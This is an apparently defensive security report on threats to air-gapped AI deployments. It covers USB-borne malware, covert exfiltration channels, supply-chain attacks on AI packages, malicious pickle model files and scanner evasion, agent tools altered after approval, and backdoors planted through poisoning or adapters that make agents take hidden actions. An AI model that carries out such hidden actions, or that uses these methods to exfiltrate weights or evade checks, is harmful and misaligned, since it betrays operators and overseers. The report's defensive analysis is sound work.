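GoldenJackal, an espionage group that nobody has tied to a particular government, used USB drives as a slow two-way connection to isolated computers. ESET found its tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, where the attack had begun by August 2019. The researchers never learned how the first internet-connected PC became infected. Any drive later plugged into that PC picked up hidden malware, probably disguised as a folder so that someone would open it on the isolated computer. The drive carried back information about the isolated computer, and the attackers chose which programs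 to send in on the next trip. Those programs ran without anyone clicking on them because the malware was already active on the isolated computer.

ESET had to infer part of this chain. It found the program that collected stolen files from the drive on the connected side, but not the one that must have copied them onto the drive on the isolated side. The overall account is still well supported, because the tools ESET recovered contain matching code for both sides of the transfer.

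A rule against running programs from removable drives would probably have stopped the first infection, which depended on a user opening the fake folder. A rule against returning import drives to the low side would have kept the replies and stolen files from getting out. Embassy staff and antivirus companies seem to have noticed little at the time. ESET published the first description of these tools in 2024, five years after the attack. By then GoldenJackal had built a second toolset and used it against a government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024.

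Attackers can reach an isolated network through a related organisation with weaker security. The security company Trend Micro observed Tropic Trooper, a group that steals defence and naval documents, move from a military hospital to the military's isolated network. Trend Micro says that the group knew some armed forces require staff to check USB drives on a quarantined machine, and so looked for related organisations with weaker habits. Attackers could reach an isolated AI model in the same way, through the site's contractors, its hardware repairers or the sister agencies that send it documents.

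### Cases disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented recent case, Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force used counterfeit USB drives carrying malware for nearly a year, the newspaper Nikkei reported in June 2026 from leaked documents. According to CyberInsider's summary of the report, the incident involved more than 50 computers, some used for classified command and control, and malware linked to earlier Chinese activity. Staff at a headquarters in Itami, near Osaka, found the malware in February 2025 because a computer was running unusually slowly. Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, adds that the drives arrived in March 2024, during earthquake relief.

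The army's findings, published in September 2026, are milder. 三村 (2026) reports in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* that a member of the force brought in the drive, despite a ban on personal drives. The headquarters then registered it as official equipment. From April 2024, staff used it on systems including some cut off from the internet, and skipped the virus check required for every use. The defence ministry describes the malware as an old type that only copies itself. It found no spread to other systems and no leak, and has not confirmed any Chinese link. Investigators could not establish how the drive was originally obtained.

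The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. They may differ partly because Nikkei's 50 computers include every machine a drive was plugged into, while the ministry counted only those the malware infected. The ministry also has an interest in making the incident sound small. But even by its account, people repeatedly connected a drive of unknown origin to isolated systems for about ten months without scanning it. An ordinary scan would very likely have caught malware that old.

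After the news broke, Mie prefecture in central Japan checked the more than 10,000 USB drives that its offices use. It found old, inactive malware on 47 of them, fewer than one in 200 (林, 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*). If an isolated site accepted 100 different drives a year from a similar population, the chance that at least one carried malware would be roughly one in three. Most such malware would achieve nothing there, but infected drives are common enough for one to turn up without anybody having targeted the site.

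Older incidents are still coming to light. In October 2026, The Register published an account of US Air Force pilots who had used infected USB drives to plan missions in Afghanistan. *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (LampLighter, 2026) excerpts that account.

Some recent reports describe tools without showing that anyone used them to breach an isolated network. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, analyses a North Korean state-backed group's campaign, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One of the group's programs carries commands and stolen data in both directions on USB drives, much as GoldenJackal's tools did. Another hides the user's files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which infect the next computer when someone opens them. Park does not name any isolated site that the group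 breached. The bait was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article, which suggests that the targets were individuals interested in North Korea's view of events.

IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* is even weaker evidence. It describes a USB worm from a China-aligned group, found in August 2025. The worm runs only on devices with IP addresses in Thailand, so it normally wouldn't run on a machine with no internet connection. It shows that state-linked groups still write malware for USB drives, but it shows little else about air gaps.

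Armed forces that depend on isolation remain concerned about people on site. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026), which followed a warning from the head of India's air force, covered insider threats to the country's air-gapped defence networks. ESET's offline frameworks are malware that also relies on someone on site. An insider who only copies files onto a drive leaves no malware for a security company to find, so a list of frameworks misses such cases.

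### Cheap measures would have stopped most of these attacks

ESET's announcement of its study (2021) lists measures against the techniques that attackers had used. Attackers often infected the connected computer through email, so ESET suggests keeping email off any machine that prepares drives for the isolated network, or running it in a separate virtual environment. It also suggests removing or disabling USB ports on isolated machines. Where that isn't practical, the site can leave ports working only on the few machines that need them and clean every drive before it goes in. ESET also recommends a Windows policy that blocks programs from running directly off removable drives, and regular inspection of the isolated machines for malware.

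The Japanese army already had two of the necessary rules, a ban on personal drives and a required virus check at each use. Staff broke both during a disaster, when they had urgent work to do and a drive was at hand. A disabled port is more reliable than a written rule, which someone in a hurry can forget. But disabling ports can't protect the one machine that has to receive imports, so that machine needs the closest attention.

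The trade publication SecurityWeek includes keeping air-gapped systems updated in its summary of defences. The advice is sound, but every patch has to be brought in from outside, so a site that patches monthly has at least twelve chances a year to bring in an infected drive. Judging by the attacks on record, patching still looks worthwhile provided that the site checks its drives, because many of the frameworks used flaws or features that Microsoft had a fix for, and they can do little with a properly cleaned drive.

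### Covert channels need malware already inside

Researchers regularly publish new covert channels, which carry data out through side effects such as heat or radio emission. The most prolific is Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent channel in which malware on the isolated PC manipulates the power controls of its USB ports, and changes in a phone's charging can then carry the data.

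In each of these demonstrations, the researchers had already put their own software on the isolated machine. A covert channel only gets data out, so an attacker still needs a drive, an insider or a tampered update to get in. The attacker also needs a receiver nearby. A rule against charging phones from isolated computers would prevent the phone version of SPECTER.

ESET found no actual or suspected use of such a channel in the 17 frameworks it studied. Others have alleged sightings, but as of 2021 nobody had publicly documented one in a real attack. Attackers probably preferred USB drives because they already travel between the two networks, hold billions of bytes and don't require someone nearby with an antenna.

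Covert channels are also limited by their speed. Laboratory rates vary enormously with the method and the distance. At 1,000 bits per second, for example, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second to send, while the 140 gigabytes (1.12 trillion bits) of a 70-billion-weight model take about 35 years. The table compares this with malware that hides 2 gigabytes on a USB drive each time somebody carries the drive out.

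| What leaves | Size | At 1,000 bits per second | By USB drive, 2 GB a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | A quarter of a second | 1 trip |
| 10,000 pages of plain text | 30 megabytes | Just under 3 days | 1 trip |
| A small adapter | 100 megabytes | About 9 days | 1 trip |
| The weights of a 70-billion-weight model | 140 gigabytes | About 35 years | 70 trips |

A covert channel would have to run continuously at about 430,000 bits per second to get the whole model out in a month. Someone could carry the same model out on USB drives in 14 working weeks at one trip a day, or in a single trip on a drive with enough space. Operators worried about theft of their model's weights should control their drives before paying for radio shielding.

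Stealing a key can amount to stealing the model, though. If a supplier ships encrypted weights and an attacker has copied the encrypted file on the low side, the attacker needs only the 32-byte key from the isolated machine, which even a very slow channel could deliver. A hardware module that never releases the key to ordinary software would protect such a site better than a limit on how much data may leave.

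### How far the record applies to AI systems

AI servers mostly run Linux, and ESET found no sign of a framework component written for anything except Windows. Malicious Windows shortcuts and autorun files do nothing on a Linux server, so an isolated AI deployment has some protection against the old tools. That isn't evidence that Linux is harder to attack. The attackers wrote Windows malware because they were targeting office documents and, at Natanz, industrial equipment controlled from Windows computers. A group that wanted something from an AI server would write malware for Linux.

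Staff often query an isolated assistant from Windows desktops, and the station that receives imported files may also run Windows. Malware on a desktop can read what the user types and what the assistant answers without infecting the server. The North Korean toolkit that Park analysed includes a program that records keystrokes and takes screenshots, although the version he describes sends data to its operators over the internet.

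A more important difference is that an AI deployment regularly imports large packages of software and model files that its owners want to install. In most of the recorded attacks, the malware was hidden on a drive that somebody was using for another purpose, and a careful scan or a locked port could keep it out. An attacker who has tampered with a package at the supplier, as happened to the network-management company SolarWinds, doesn't need to trick anybody into opening a fake folder. We can learn little from the recorded USB attacks about how often that would work across an air gap.

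Sabotage without a channel for sending data out may also be easier against an AI system than it was at Natanz. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one unusual plant. Many isolated AI deployments use models and server software that anyone can download, so an attacker can build a close copy and practise on it until the attack works. This removes much of the uncertainty that makes blind sabotage difficult, although the attacker still won't know the site's documents, settings or schedule.

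These cases can't be used to work out how often air gaps fail, because nobody knows how many isolated networks exist or how many have withstood attacks. The 17 frameworks are only those that somebody discovered and made public. Security companies find most new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and ESET points out that isolated machines send none. Several of the frameworks had been active for many years before anyone exposed them.

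The discovered cases probably also overrepresent malware with noticeable effects. The Japanese infection was discovered because a self-copying program slowed a computer. A program that altered one file, or made an assistant give bad advice on one subject, would give staff much less reason to investigate. Staff who noticed the bad advice might reasonably blame the model, since models make mistakes anyway.

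Every framework in the study used USB drives, which shows what worked against networks where people carried these drives around. This isn't evidence that data diodes or guards are safer, because the study doesn't cover how many of the victims had them.

None of ESET's 17 frameworks or the later GoldenJackal, Japanese and North Korean cases involved a known breach of an air-gapped AI system. This offers little reassurance, because ESET's list stops in 2020, before organisations began to put large language models on classified networks, and GoldenJackal's embassy tools took five years to become public. With the same delay, an attack that began this year on an isolated model would become public in 2031.

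## Compromised software and model files

A supply-chain compromise is an attack on a supplier or component that reaches victims inside a product they trust and install themselves. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats updates separately from first delivery because updates often spread automatically, without manual review, through a channel the customer already trusts. An air gap stops updates from spreading automatically, but staff may still install them without reviewing the code.

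### From source code to an isolated server

An attacker can tamper with a software update at any stage, from writing the source code to switching on the new version. For an inference server, a build machine combines the developers' source code with its dependencies, which are packages written by other people, into an installable file. The supplier signs the file and publishes it for public download. Low-side staff copy it to an offline mirror, a private store of the packages the site uses, and carry the mirror's contents across. An administrator on the high side then installs the new version and switches it on.

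| Stage | How a malicious change can enter | Why it still looks legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A trusted developer turns malicious, or someone steals a developer's account | The change is in the official code |
| Dependencies | An attacker alters a package that the product relies on | The supplier's own code is clean |
| Build | Malware on the build machine inserts code | The source code passes review |
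| Signing | An attacker gets the supplier's system to sign a bad file | The signature is valid |
| Distribution | An attacker uploads a bad version with a stolen access token | It has the official name and comes from the official page |
| Offline mirror | The mirror copies a bad version before the supplier withdraws it | The site's machines trust the mirror |
| Import | Someone swaps a file after the last check | The transfer log lists an approved item |
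| Installation | The package runs its own setup program | The administrator started it |

Checking a file's signature detects only changes made after signing, so an attacker is better off tampering with the file before it is signed, at stages the customer can't see.

Some attackers compromise software at its source. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. One of its maintainers spent about two years earning the project's trust before adding a backdoor. An AI site can import a compression library without choosing it, because other software depends on it.

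### SolarWinds had 18,000 downloads and about 100 victims

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 it sent customers validly signed updates that contained spyware.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months when they made a test run in October 2019. They put a program on the build machines that inserted malicious code, later named SUNBURST, into the Orion software during the build. They didn't change Orion's source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The altered versions were released between March and June 2020.

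The spying went unnoticed for almost nine months, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems, which it traced to Orion, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. Orion's customers included government departments with far more security staff than most isolated AI sites will have.

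Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, according to SolarWinds' records. The company later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them, based on a sample of internet address lookups that showed whose servers had communicated with the attackers. The White House counted about 100 private organisations and nine federal agencies, according to CSIS. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but the two figures are close, and by either count the attackers exploited well under 1% of the customers who had downloaded their code.

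The gap is so large because SUNBURST gave the attackers a way into thousands of networks, but they used it only on the few they cared about. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners judged that the operation was intelligence gathering, likely by a Russian group, and that only a much smaller number of the 18,000 had suffered any follow-on activity. Russia denied involvement.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way. This defends well against the kind of attack SolarWinds suffered, but customers have to rely on the company's assurance that it works. It also would not detect malicious source code, because all three builds would include it.

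### What the same update would have done behind an air gap

SolarWinds says the attack "could not have" affected customers who installed the update on a server without internet access. This is true of spying, because SUNBURST needed instructions from the attackers' server and could not reach it from an isolated machine. But the malicious code was still on the machine, inside a program that administrators trusted to monitor their network.

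If the attackers had written the malicious code to erase disks on a fixed date, the isolated servers would have lost their disks along with the connected ones, and the number of victims could have approached the number of installations. Spies don't do this because it would end their access, and an attacker who wants one particular target may not want to provoke 18,000 victims. But code can limit the damage without outside help by checking the machine's name or the software around it before acting. Stuxnet, for example, was built for one plant's equipment.

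Malicious code can do more on its own in an AI deployment than in a network monitor. An inference server handles every question and answer as readable text, so an altered one could change the answers on one subject, and it could load weights other than those staff approved. An update could also bring in code that gets stolen documents across the air gap by hiding them on outgoing USB drives, as GoldenJackal's tools did.

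Isolation also slows the clean-up. When the compromise became public, the US government ordered users to disconnect Orion. Staff at an isolated site learn of such an order only if somebody passes it on, and they have to get the clean version from the same supplier and by the same route as the compromised one. A site that imported an altered version in June 2020 and received the warning the day it was issued would still have had the code on its network for about half a year.

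### Attacks on AI packages in 2026

In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets other software use many models through one interface. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. An isolated site might use it to put several local models behind one address.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public Python package repository. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, they got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline. Security scanners make good targets because they often have access to everything they check. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, traced the campaign through Trivy and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM.

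The malware ran on installation and sent the machine's passwords and access keys to the attackers. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI quarantined the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM had earlier put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Willison (2026) had cited an analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best available because it operates the store and published its count later, though a download doesn't always lead to an installation.

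Two and a half hours is fast compared with SolarWinds, but luck played a large part. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. People tend to investigate a crash. Three days later the same campaign hit Telnyx, a package for telephone services, which PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine.

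LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026), and the first clean version came out on 30 March. LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. The project found that the attacker had used stolen developer credentials to point the official pipeline at a lookalike copy of the source code (Neely, *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, 2026). The release stayed up for about two hours, and nobody knew how many systems had installed it.

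This second attack is more worrying than the first for an isolated site. After the March attacks, PyPI advised projects to require a review before each release. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the October attackers used their stolen tokens to both submit and approve the malicious packages, and that Docker images also carried the malware. A site that checked the signature would have found it valid. According to Neely, customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected, which is a small argument for buying from a separate channel.

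The October malware also ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the mechanism as Python's startup hooks. Much AI software is written in Python, so one bad package can reach the inference server, the document search and the test scripts on the same machine.

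In November 2026, attackers used a similar method on Microsoft's official Agent Framework package, which developers use to build AI agents (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, 19 November 2026). They released two malicious versions 33 minutes apart. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the code ran every time Python started and searched for keys to Microsoft's cloud and to software build systems.

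All of these attackers wanted credentials, but malware on the high side would have had no way to send them out. The low side is more exposed because the machine that downloads packages and fills the mirror has an internet connection. If staff install a package there to test it, the malware can steal any keys on that machine. If those include the key that marks imports as approved, the attacker can create an import and mark it as approved.

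A mirror can also preserve a bad version. PyPI's quarantine stops new downloads but doesn't delete the copy in a site's mirror, where it may remain for weeks until the next transfer. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version each time, and a mirror that did the same during the two and a half hours the malware was available would have copied it. A site may also use LiteLLM without knowing it, because other packages depend on it. The analysis that Willison cites found 2,337 such packages, 88% of which allowed the malicious version to be installed.

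Quick discovery in these cases depended on thousands of connected users, some of whom noticed something odd and reported it. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM. An attacker targeting isolated sites would write code that did nothing noticeable on connected machines, so users of those machines might never report it.

### How loading a model can run a program

Loading a model file can compromise a computer, because some formats store instructions as well as numbers. The most common such format is pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the model in memory, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file.

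*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) divides the risky steps into those that fetch a function from the software on the computer, those that call a function, and those that alter an existing object. Harmless models use such steps to rebuild their layers, but a malicious file can use them to call a function that, for example, deletes files or starts another program. This happens while the file is loading, with all the permissions of the program that opened it. The format is designed to work this way, so there is no bug to patch.

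Safer formats have existed for years, but pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular of these repositories had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Few of these files are likely to be malicious. The researchers inspected 706 by hand and found them all harmless. These were the 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and 685 that had no valid scan result. They didn't inspect the thousands labelled safe or marked for caution, and popular models are probably safer than obscure ones. Still, a well-known model is unlikely to contain malicious code unless somebody is targeting the site that imports it or has broken into the publisher's account.

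PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has a restricted loading mode that permits only the steps on an approved list. This is much safer, but it also rejects harmless models that need a step not on the list. Qin and colleagues note that another restricted loader, presented in *PickleBall* (2025), refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family, which finds objects in images. An administrator with a deadline may well turn the restriction off to load a rejected model.

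An attacker can also tamper with files other than the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists adapters, model code, tokenizers and dependencies among the vulnerable parts. Models with an unusual design often come with Python scripts, which the loading program runs if the user permits it. Many also come with a chat template, a short script that arranges the conversation into the layout the model expects. If the server runs templates without restrictions, a malicious one can execute commands. Even with restrictions, it can add instructions to every conversation, because templates normally add text around the user's question.

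SafeTensors and GGUF, the two main formats that store data without loading instructions, completely prevent attacks that rely on pickle. They don't protect against scripts elsewhere in the model's folder, and a GGUF file usually contains the chat template too. The program that reads the file may also have a flaw that a malformed file can exploit, although a simple format makes such flaws less likely. The model's weights may produce hidden behaviour, which no file format can prevent.

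### Model scanners miss attacks and flag harmless files

A model scanner checks a file for dangerous steps without loading it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
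|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Existing scanners mostly check the names of the functions a file uses. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions, so an attacker can look for an unlisted one that does the same damage. *PickleBall* demonstrated this in 2025 with malicious files that ModelScan passed as harmless. Fickling permits only a short list of functions and flags everything else. It catches nearly all attacks but also flags 99.5% of harmless files, so a flag is almost no evidence that a file is malicious.

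The false alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms for each real one, while DITTO would raise about seven. A person reviewing PickleScan's alarms would soon stop looking closely.

DITTO does better because it traces what a file would do with each function, without running it, and asks a language model whether that looks like normal loading. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although its developers describe the missed files as obvious demonstrations that did no real harm. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. These are the developers' own results, on a test set that includes attacks they had invented. An attacker could also plant text in the file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. The developers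 report only preliminary tests of this, in which DITTO still recognised the attack.

An isolated site could use such a tool because DITTO's default language model is openly available. The site can run the model on its own hardware instead of sending traces to a cloud service, as the researchers did. A scan takes about four seconds on average, which is negligible compared with the behavioural testing a new model needs anyway.

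Scanners can also fail to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built 135 groups of test files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 groups (49.6%) and failed to finish on 48 of the malicious ones. ModelAudit, another scanner, detected all the malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the harmless ones. Combining the scanners removed none of these false alarms.

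A site that treats "no threat found" as "safe" could let in a file that the scanner never finished examining. Scanner labels sometimes encourage this mistake. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a scanner on Hugging Face that reported "No issue" for files in a format it didn't support. An import station should reject any file for which the scanner gives no clear verdict.

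For most sites, it would be simpler and better to refuse pickle files altogether. About nine in ten of the popular repositories in Qin and colleagues' sample contained none, so the rule would exclude few of them. A site that needs one of the others can convert the file on the low side, though conversion complicates signatures. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends inspecting an imported model in a secure development zone before running it in the working environment. If that zone holds no secrets and has no route to the high side, malicious code that the scanner missed will have little to steal or damage there. The code's behavior may also reveal it during inspection, unless it is written to delay its activity.

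### Inference servers have ordinary flaws with serious effects

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent with more than 1,400 vulnerability rules for over 75 AI components, including widely used inference servers such as Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp.

Many of the worst problems are mundane, such as a server that requires no password. Anyone who can reach it can use its processors, copy its models or replace them with altered ones. Some workflow tools that people run alongside the server are built to execute code, so anyone with access to them effectively controls the machine. Other flaws are in how a server handles incoming data, like the Ollama flaw that exposed the server's memory.

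Every user inside an air gap can still exploit such a flaw, and so can malware on their desktops. Developers of internal systems often skip passwords because they assume that everyone on the network is trustworthy, which is a poor assumption on a network with a million users. An outsider may also be able to exploit the flaw. For example, if it is in the code that reads model files, an outsider can trigger it with a malicious file that staff carry in.

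Operators of an isolated site may have trouble detecting security problems in their AI software. Yang and colleagues explain that ordinary security scanners often don't recognise AI servers and can't always tell an old version from a new one. Most scanners rely on version numbers that can be put in order, but llama.cpp uses build numbers instead, and other projects use development tags or a label such as "latest", which refers to a different version every few weeks. On an isolated network, "latest" may mean whatever was newest when someone last updated the local mirror.

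Tencent's scanner uses fingerprints and version rules specific to AI software. The rules are open source, so a site can import them, but they go out of date. A match on the version number proves only that the installed version has a known flaw, and the site may have switched off the affected feature.

Containment helps more than scanning against flaws that nobody has found yet. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, which restrict what a program can reach on the rest of the computer. If the inference server can read only its own weights and the questions it receives, an attacker who takes it over can still alter the answers but doesn't automatically get access to the document store.

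### Agent tools can change after approval

When a site adds an agent tool, someone normally reviews it and decides what it may do. Kan and colleagues found that in seven widely used agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, those permissions can still apply after an update replaces the tool's code.

Researchers tested malicious updates by adding hidden actions to harmless tools while keeping each tool's name, description and inputs the same. The updated tools still returned the expected results, but they also did something the user hadn't asked for, such as disclosing a planted password or changing a local file. The hidden action succeeded in 97.6% of cases, and the agent still completed the user's legitimate task in 95.9%.

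The high success rate is not very surprising, because the malicious code ran inside the tool, where the model couldn't see it or refuse to run it. Kan and colleagues also gave their attacker control of the tool's release channel from the start. Gaining that control is the difficult part in practice, although the LiteLLM attackers managed it twice in one year. The more useful finding is that none of the frameworks tied its approval to the code that somebody had reviewed. Some ask the user to confirm each use of a tool, but they don't show whether the tool's code has changed.

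Defences that look for malicious instructions in the model's input don't help here, because the input contains none. A file check can detect that the code has changed, but not whether the change is malicious. Code review can, in principle, identify a malicious change, but an attacker can make the added code hard to understand. Monitoring the tool while it runs catches some attacks, but it uses extra computing time and misses code that acts only under particular conditions.

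An air gap prevents a compromised tool from fetching its own updates from the internet or sending stolen passwords directly out, but the tool can still change local files. Its code can also change after review. If staff refresh the internal mirror every month and the agent framework installs the newest version it finds there, a tool reviewed in January may be running different code in February with the same permissions.

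An isolated site is well placed to fix this by recording the hash of the code that the reviewer approved and withdrawing the tool's permissions whenever the hash changes. Kan and colleagues object that such checks disrupt legitimate maintenance, which is a fair complaint for a developer whose tools update several times a week. The checks would be less disruptive at a site that imports updates once a month, because somebody must already approve each import.

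Scanners probably won't help the reviewers much. OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose users share "skills", packages of instructions and scripts, through a public registry called ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 of these skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and all three scanners flagged just 0.69% of all the skills tested. The registry's own final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills, about one in 330.

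*After the Party* (2026) found similarly inconsistent results, with three scanners disagreeing on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. When the researchers checked a sample against a reference they had constructed, only about half of the flags from VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, were correct. This is partly because a skill can be dangerous without containing malware. A plain English sentence telling the agent to copy a folder somewhere is enough, and antivirus engines don't look for that. A site that imports a few dozen tools can have someone read them all, but a site that imports a few thousand is back to trusting the publishers.

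## Backdoors in model weights

A backdoor in a model's weights is behaviour that the model learned in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger. File scanners don't find it because the file contains only numbers, with no malicious instructions. An air gap doesn't keep it out either, since staff import the weights on purpose. Researchers have planted such backdoors in many experimental models. They got better at detecting them in 2026, but no published test can show that a large model has no backdoors.

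### How numbers can hold a hidden rule

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the correct continuation of each example text becomes more likely. If an attacker adds examples in which insecure code follows a rare phrase, the trigger, and leaves all the other examples normal, the weights that best fit both kinds of example make the output depend on that phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two probability distributions produced by one set of weights. The model draws its answer y from p_t(y|x) if the input x contains the trigger, and from its ordinary distribution p_b(y|x) otherwise.

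The inference server multiplies the numbers that represent the input by the weights, layer after layer. A trigger changes the intermediate results, which pushes later layers towards the attacker's output. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria Paris traced this process in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, which continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. They found separate internal patterns for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the output language. Suppressing some of these patterns stopped the language switch, and activating others caused it without any trigger.

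A model's useful skills work much like a backdoor. For example, a model writes more formally when the request mentions a judge, and this is also a conditional rule that nobody wrote down. An inspector who could list every such rule would still have to decide which ones were malicious.

Early triggers were strings of characters that would look out of place in a normal question. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift towards triggers that depend on meaning and blend into ordinary text. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists several kinds of trigger: dates, places, political contexts, the names of connected tools, and details that build up over several turns of a conversation.

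Fine-tuning a model can itself trigger a backdoor, according to research that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. NVIDIA promises that agencies can train an imported model on their own records, but this training could activate a backdoor in a model that passed every test on arrival.

### Who can plant a backdoor

| Who | What they control | What limits them | Does the developer's signature help? |
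|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | All the training data, the settings and the tests | Colleagues may notice, and discovery would ruin the business | No |
| A poisoner of training data | Some web pages, or examples written for a contractor | They can't be sure the developer will use their text, and can't test the result beforehand | No |
| The maker of an adapter or modified model | A second, smaller round of training | The site has to choose that version | Only by showing that the file isn't the original |
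| Someone who swaps the file in transit | The whole file | The swap has to get past the site's checks | Yes |

Matsuoka argues that developers have the broadest opportunity to add a backdoor, but anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a published model can add one too. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list insiders with privileged access to model versions, who could replace the weights after the site has finished checking them.

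Adapters are an easy way to put a backdoor in a model. In the BadAgent experiments, which Matsuoka summarises, researchers trained adapters for models with 6 to 13 billion weights. When a trigger appeared, the resulting agents took hidden actions such as downloading malware. The researchers needed at most 500 malicious examples, and the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. Further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%, so a site can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. In the main experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples were malicious, which is easy for the adapter's maker to arrange but very hard for anyone else.

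### About 250 poisoned documents were enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison because they are trained on enormous amounts of text.

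The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The goal was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

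The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. To reach 0.1%, a share assumed in earlier work, an attacker would have had to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could plausibly write 250 web pages in a few weeks.

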